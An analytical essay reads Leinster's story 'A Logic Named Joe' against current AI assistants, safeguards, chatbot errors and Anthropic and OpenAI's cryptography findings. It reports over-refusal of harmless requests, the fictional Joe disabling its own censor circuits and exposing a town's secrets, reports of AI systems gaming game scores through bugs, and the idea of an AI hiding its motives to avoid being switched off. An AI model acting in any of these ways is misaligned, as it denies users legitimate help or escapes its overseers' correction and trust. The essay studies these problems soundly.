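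In *Failing to predict at all things like home computers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter credits Leinster with predicting "an accidentally emerging AI". The accident is a poor match for today's AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. A tiny flaw makes Joe different from every other logic. Developers build AI assistants on purpose, by training a model on enormous quantities of text, and then run many copies of it, so any flaw introduced in training is in every copy.

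Other admirers say that Leinster predicted misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers or users didn't intend. Leinster described the problem more simply in a 1951 summary, saying that the machine wants to be useful but "hasn't discrimination". He used the word in its older sense, the ability to tell things apart. Joe can't tell which requests it should grant and which it shouldn't, or doesn't see why the difference matters.

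### Refusing a request

The censor block is a separate part of the network, and it returns the same message to a child asking about sex and to a husband asking about murder. Once Joe has disabled it, no other part of the system blocks answers.

Developers of AI assistants combine training, filters and written rules as safeguards. The closest equivalent to Leinster's censor block is a filter outside the model that checks requests and answers. Training has no counterpart in the story. Developers train the model itself to decline some requests, so the system that can work out a dangerous answer also tends to withhold it. If Joe had been trained this way and the training had worked, it would have refused the repairman even with all the censor circuits disabled.

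In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries, and the model should ordinarily treat a user's instructions as the clearest signal of what that person values. This is close to asking for the judgment that Joe lacks, although the published rules only describe what the company wants, and a model may not follow them.

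The repairman punches "How can I get rid of my wife?" as a joke. The question could easily be about divorce, and an assistant with any judgment would have asked what he meant. The logic asks only about her hair colour, then tells him, though he hasn't asked, that no court can convict him.

Judgment can also fail by blocking too much. When one of the repairmen first sees Joe's notice, he worries that the censor circuits will block people's questions and that "there's gonna be a lotta complaints." AI companies did get those complaints. In February 2024 Slashdot reported on Goody-2, a parody chatbot that refused to discuss cute animals partly because doing so might encourage people to treat wildlife as human. Its makers were mocking a tone that users of real chatbots already knew. Hargadon (2026) still described models that refused harmless creative requests, and the refusals varied with the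 language of the request.

### Answers that nobody had stored

Blocking access to data plates can't stop Joe from working out an answer, and AI developers have a similar problem. They can keep a dangerous document out of a model's training data, but that wouldn't prevent the model from discovering something dangerous that no document contains.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, announced discoveries of this kind in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms, and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards,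 which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

The companies have therefore restricted access to the finished answer, whereas Leinster's technicians tried to lock up the ingredients. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping other people develop new attacks, because a model that has found a weakness once could presumably find it again for somebody else. Neither step affects anyone else's model. Two companies reached such results independently, so a third might too.

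Leinster seems unusually prescient about AI making discoveries. Yu, who scored works of fiction against the real development of AI, gave all of the top five zero for research discovery, including Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in first place, and Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. Yu also found no story written before 2017 in which widely used chatbots were followed within a few years by agents that discover new mathematics. Leinster doesn't describe that progress either, but in his story Joe takes about two hours to turn a household question-answering service into one that produces original science.

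Leinster's premise that recorded facts can replace experiments suits mathematics better than chemistry, since a proof needs no laboratory. The weaknesses in cryptography are mathematical, but the shoe-polish poison depends on what happens inside a human body, so a chemist would want experimental evidence that it works.

### Whose fault the harm is

Most of the harm in the story comes from misuse, where a person uses a working system for a bad end. The boy with the counterfeiting machine, the robbers, and the customers who have other people's money moved into their accounts all know what they are doing. So does the woman in the suburbs who asks how to make sure her husband won't run around any more.

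The people with plans for the human race are a harder case because they mean well. Besides the preacher, there is a group who think everyone would be better off living in the woods "with the ants an' poison ivy". They ask how to make humanity abandon its cities, and they almost have their answer when Ducky stops the service. This is also misuse, because they want to impose a way of life on millions of people who haven't agreed to it, and the logics are giving them the help they asked for.

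The misalignment in the story lies in what Joe does without being asked. No customer asked it to block the censors or start a new service. The clearest example is the search for Ducky. Laurine wants to find an old boyfriend, which is a common enough request, but Joe chooses to do it by giving out the whole town's secrets. When Ducky's wife tries to call the butcher, the screen recites her debts.

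Much of the misuse also depends on the misalignment, since an ordinary logic would have refused to plan a murder. But Joe's aim is close to that of its makers. The Logics Company wanted a useful service with some limits, and Joe removed the limits because they made the service less useful.

Ducky sees this problem when it concerns him. Driving around in a panic, he thinks of asking the service how to get out of his mess, but decides that it would only give him a "foolproof way to bump Laurine off". He wants peace, and he expects a plan that would remove the person disturbing it. This is only his guess, but AI developers know the pattern. Beall mentions numerous reports of AI systems that got the highest score by using bugs in a game or loopholes in the rules, which met the stated goal in a way nobody wanted.

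Leinster offers much less on another kind of misalignment, in which a machine hides its goals. Beall thinks a sapient AI would almost certainly conceal its motives if revealing them might get it switched off. Ducky half suspects Joe of this at the factory, but when he asks for the altered logic's address, the screen gives it to him.

### A machine that can't be wrong

Ducky takes it for granted that a logic can neither make a mistake nor lie. AI assistants are furthest from the story here.

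Before the American elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. NPR reported the results that month in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. In October, 14 per cent of the answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers on elections.

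Voting arrangements are the kind of recorded fact a logic would fetch from a data plate. In the story, looking up such facts is easy, while deriving new ones requires an altered machine. The companies whose models found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography also make assistants that give people wrong information about how to vote. An assistant normally composes an answer from what it learned in training and anything it looks up, and mistakes from either source can appear in a fluent answer.

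Lawyers have learned this in public. Willison (2025) had assumed that an early, embarrassing case would warn off the whole profession, but by late May 2025 a database listed 116 such cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month. Most of the people involved had professional reasons to check, so the figure probably reflects their trust in the software as much as the software's faults.

Ducky finds Joe by asking a pay-logic and believing the answers, which also depends on the machine being truthful. In *Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic*, JSO (2026) describes getting inconsistent answers from a paid version of ChatGPT. JSO repeatedly asked whether a disjunctive syllogism, an argument of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B", was sound, meaning that its conclusion follows and its premises are true. The answer changed from a qualified yes to no and back to yes, though JSO had supplied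 no new relevant information. ChatGPT also confused whether the premises were true with whether anyone had independently shown them to be true.

This one conversation can't show how often such things happen, but it is enough to undermine Ducky's method, which needs a machine that gives the right answer the first time.

Errors don't make dangerous questions safe, either. A wrong recipe for a poison might fail, or it might hurt someone the user didn't mean to hurt. A person who can't tell good answers from bad ones may act on both.

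### Pulling the plug

Joe is easy to stop once Ducky knows where it is, because disconnecting that one set ends the service on every logic.

An assistant that runs only on its developer's computers is a little like Joe. Millions of people may be using it, but the company can change or withdraw it for all of them. An open-weight model is different, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run a copy. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't recall the copies on other people's machines. Leinster's story would match this case if the factory had built Joe's flaw into every logic it sold and each logic could work without the tank. Ducky would then have had to replace all of those logics instead of just Joe.

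The technician's argument against shutting down the tank applies here too. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customize and good at the work. They consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They don't object to downloadable models as such, since they also want to build up American open models. A company that removed a model would delete only its own copy.

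Hargadon describes open models as more restrictive than closed ones with creative requests. He thinks this is because their developers have no contract with users that would shift legal liability. But developers can't enforce those restrictions once the model is running on someone else's computer.

Unplugging Joe also does nothing about the answers people already have. Everyone who was playing pinochle in the repair shop has read how to kill a blonde woman with green shoe polish. The drunk's patented drink for sobering up is on sale. For a couple of years afterwards, the police keep finding improved burglars' tools and keys that open any known lock.

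### Which answers to withhold

Ducky says things were going to pot because of "too many answers being given to too many questions", and he decides to "let sleepin' problems lie". His caution is reasonable in his position, because although most of the customers want soup recipes or gossip, one successful Superior Man or one well-funded preacher could change everyone's life. The argument for withholding an answer is strongest when a single user could do great harm to people who never touched the machine, and the cryptographic findings plausibly fit that description.

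Leinster's story supports the opposite lesson, that censorship also keeps useful knowledge from people, less directly than it may seem to. The drink that sobers people up and the method for cold emission of electrons both appear after the censor blocks fail, but nothing in the story suggests that the blocks had been holding them back. Nobody had thought of using logics that way. Joe could have offered the same advice with the blocks still working, and people would have had most of the benefits without the murders.

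The technicians' attempt to clamp off data plates is better evidence. Miners and road builders presumably need the facts about high explosives, and a plate that "just barely might give advice on the fine points of murder" could hold most of chemistry and medicine. Once a machine can derive a harmful answer from harmless facts, people who try to prevent this by removing facts will never know when they have removed enough.

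Unlike Joe, which gives people whatever they ask for, the machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) protect people whether they like it or not. Beall credits the story with introducing the idea that machines devoted to human safety could have undesirable consequences.

Critics of present-day safeguards tend to ask who makes the decisions. Hargadon argues that a company sets its guardrails according to the risks it is willing to run, so a debate about whether they are too strict by some ethical standard may be beside the point. That convincingly explains a refusal to help with a harmless poem, but it works less well for a recipe for poison, which a company has ethical as well as legal reasons to withhold. Reboot's *ai alignment is censorship* focuses more on governments, which can pressure AI companies through laws and fines. It calls alignment a form of censorship so that the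 public can hold the companies, and the states behind them, to account. The word covers both a refusal to explain how to commit a murder and a refusal to criticize a government, which need different defences. But the demand for accountability is fair, and nobody in Leinster's story can make it, because the censor's message appeals to "Public Policy" without naming anyone a customer could argue with.

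Someone who withholds an answer usually still has it, as Ducky would if he asked Joe how to stop being old and kept the reply to himself. Anthropic and OpenAI have a similar advantage. They know which algorithms are weak, and both have brought their own move to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. They have behaved better than Ducky in one important respect, because they told the public that the weaknesses exist and there are sound standards everyone else can move to, while Ducky tells nobody. Still, outsiders who haven't seen the findings have to take the companies' word, or a government's, for how serious they are.

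The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser took up the question that month in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She favours careful disclosure and opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Ducky can leave things as they are because the accident has happened only once and he has the result in his cellar. He briefly considers a third course, finding out whether Joe "could be tamed, somehow, and got to work just reasonable", and then thinks that it could make him a couple of million dollars.
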